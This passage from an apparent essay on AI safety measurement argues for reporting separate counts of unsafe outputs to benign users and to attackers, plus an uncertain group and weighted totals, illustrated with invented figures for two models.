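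Separate counts are compatible with valuing victims equally. Public health agencies record deaths from accidents and homicides separately because preventing them takes different measures, without valuing either group of victims less. A moral objection to separate counts is that victims suffer equally whatever the user intended, so intent alone shouldn't change the weight of an injury. That objection applies to totals of injuries, but the totals for models A and B count outputs, which differ in how likely they are to injure anyone.

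The most practical objection to two separate figures is that nobody may count the ambiguous cases. Suppose a company has 1,000 unsafe outputs, of which 700 clearly went to benign users and 200 to attackers. If one team reports the first group and another reports the second, the remaining 100 go unreported. They may include some of the most serious cases, such as conversations with people in distress whose intentions are hard to read.

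The company can prevent this by starting from the total and requiring every case to be placed in a category. It also has to let reviewers record uncertainty. CSET's coders marked 24% of incidents as unclear, but under MIT's scheme only about 1% went into "other". The schemes cover different questions and different incidents, so the gap doesn't prove that either is wrong. Still, a very small uncertain group may mean that reviewers had to choose a category even when the evidence was weak.

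### Reporting both counts and a total

A compromise is to publish both counts, a count of uncertain cases, and a weighted total with the weights shown. Prompt injection cases and cases where distressed people get around safeguards would each be listed separately. The uncertain group would contain only cases where the evidence doesn't establish what the user wanted.

Suppose reviewers attribute 900 of model A's outputs to benign users and 1,800 to attackers, and leave 300 uncertain. For model B, they attribute 4,500 to benign users and 180 to attackers, and leave 520 uncertain. In each range below, the lower total counts every uncertain output as harm to benign users, and the higher total counts every one as extracted by attackers.

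| Weight of an extracted output | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 5,200 | A |
| 2.5 | 5,700 to 6,150 | 5,470 to 6,250 | Unclear |
| 10 | 19,200 to 21,900 | 6,820 to 11,500 | B |

The uncertain cases affect the choice only when the weight is close to the point where the models tie, so a company could often decide without settling all of them. If the ranges overlapped, reviewing those cases more carefully would be worth the expense.

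With this format, a company could move embarrassing cases into the uncertain group, so outside reviewers should sample that group too. The ranges also leave out labelling errors among the cases that reviewers considered clear. A company could make either model look safer by choosing the weights after seeing the results, so it should fix them beforehand and publish the weight at which its decision would change. For A and B, that weight is about 2.2 before allowing for uncertain cases. Readers can judge whether the true weight is above or below 2.2 more easily than they can estimate it exactly.

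Sometimes the weights are too uncertain for a total to be worth publishing. Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, and the same rule would suit the weights. In the first invented example, making the attackers' events a hundred times as severe raised w from one eighth to 12.5, which is already the widest range the rule allows. A company that was also unsure how many attackers act on what they obtain would have to publish the two counts without a weighted total.
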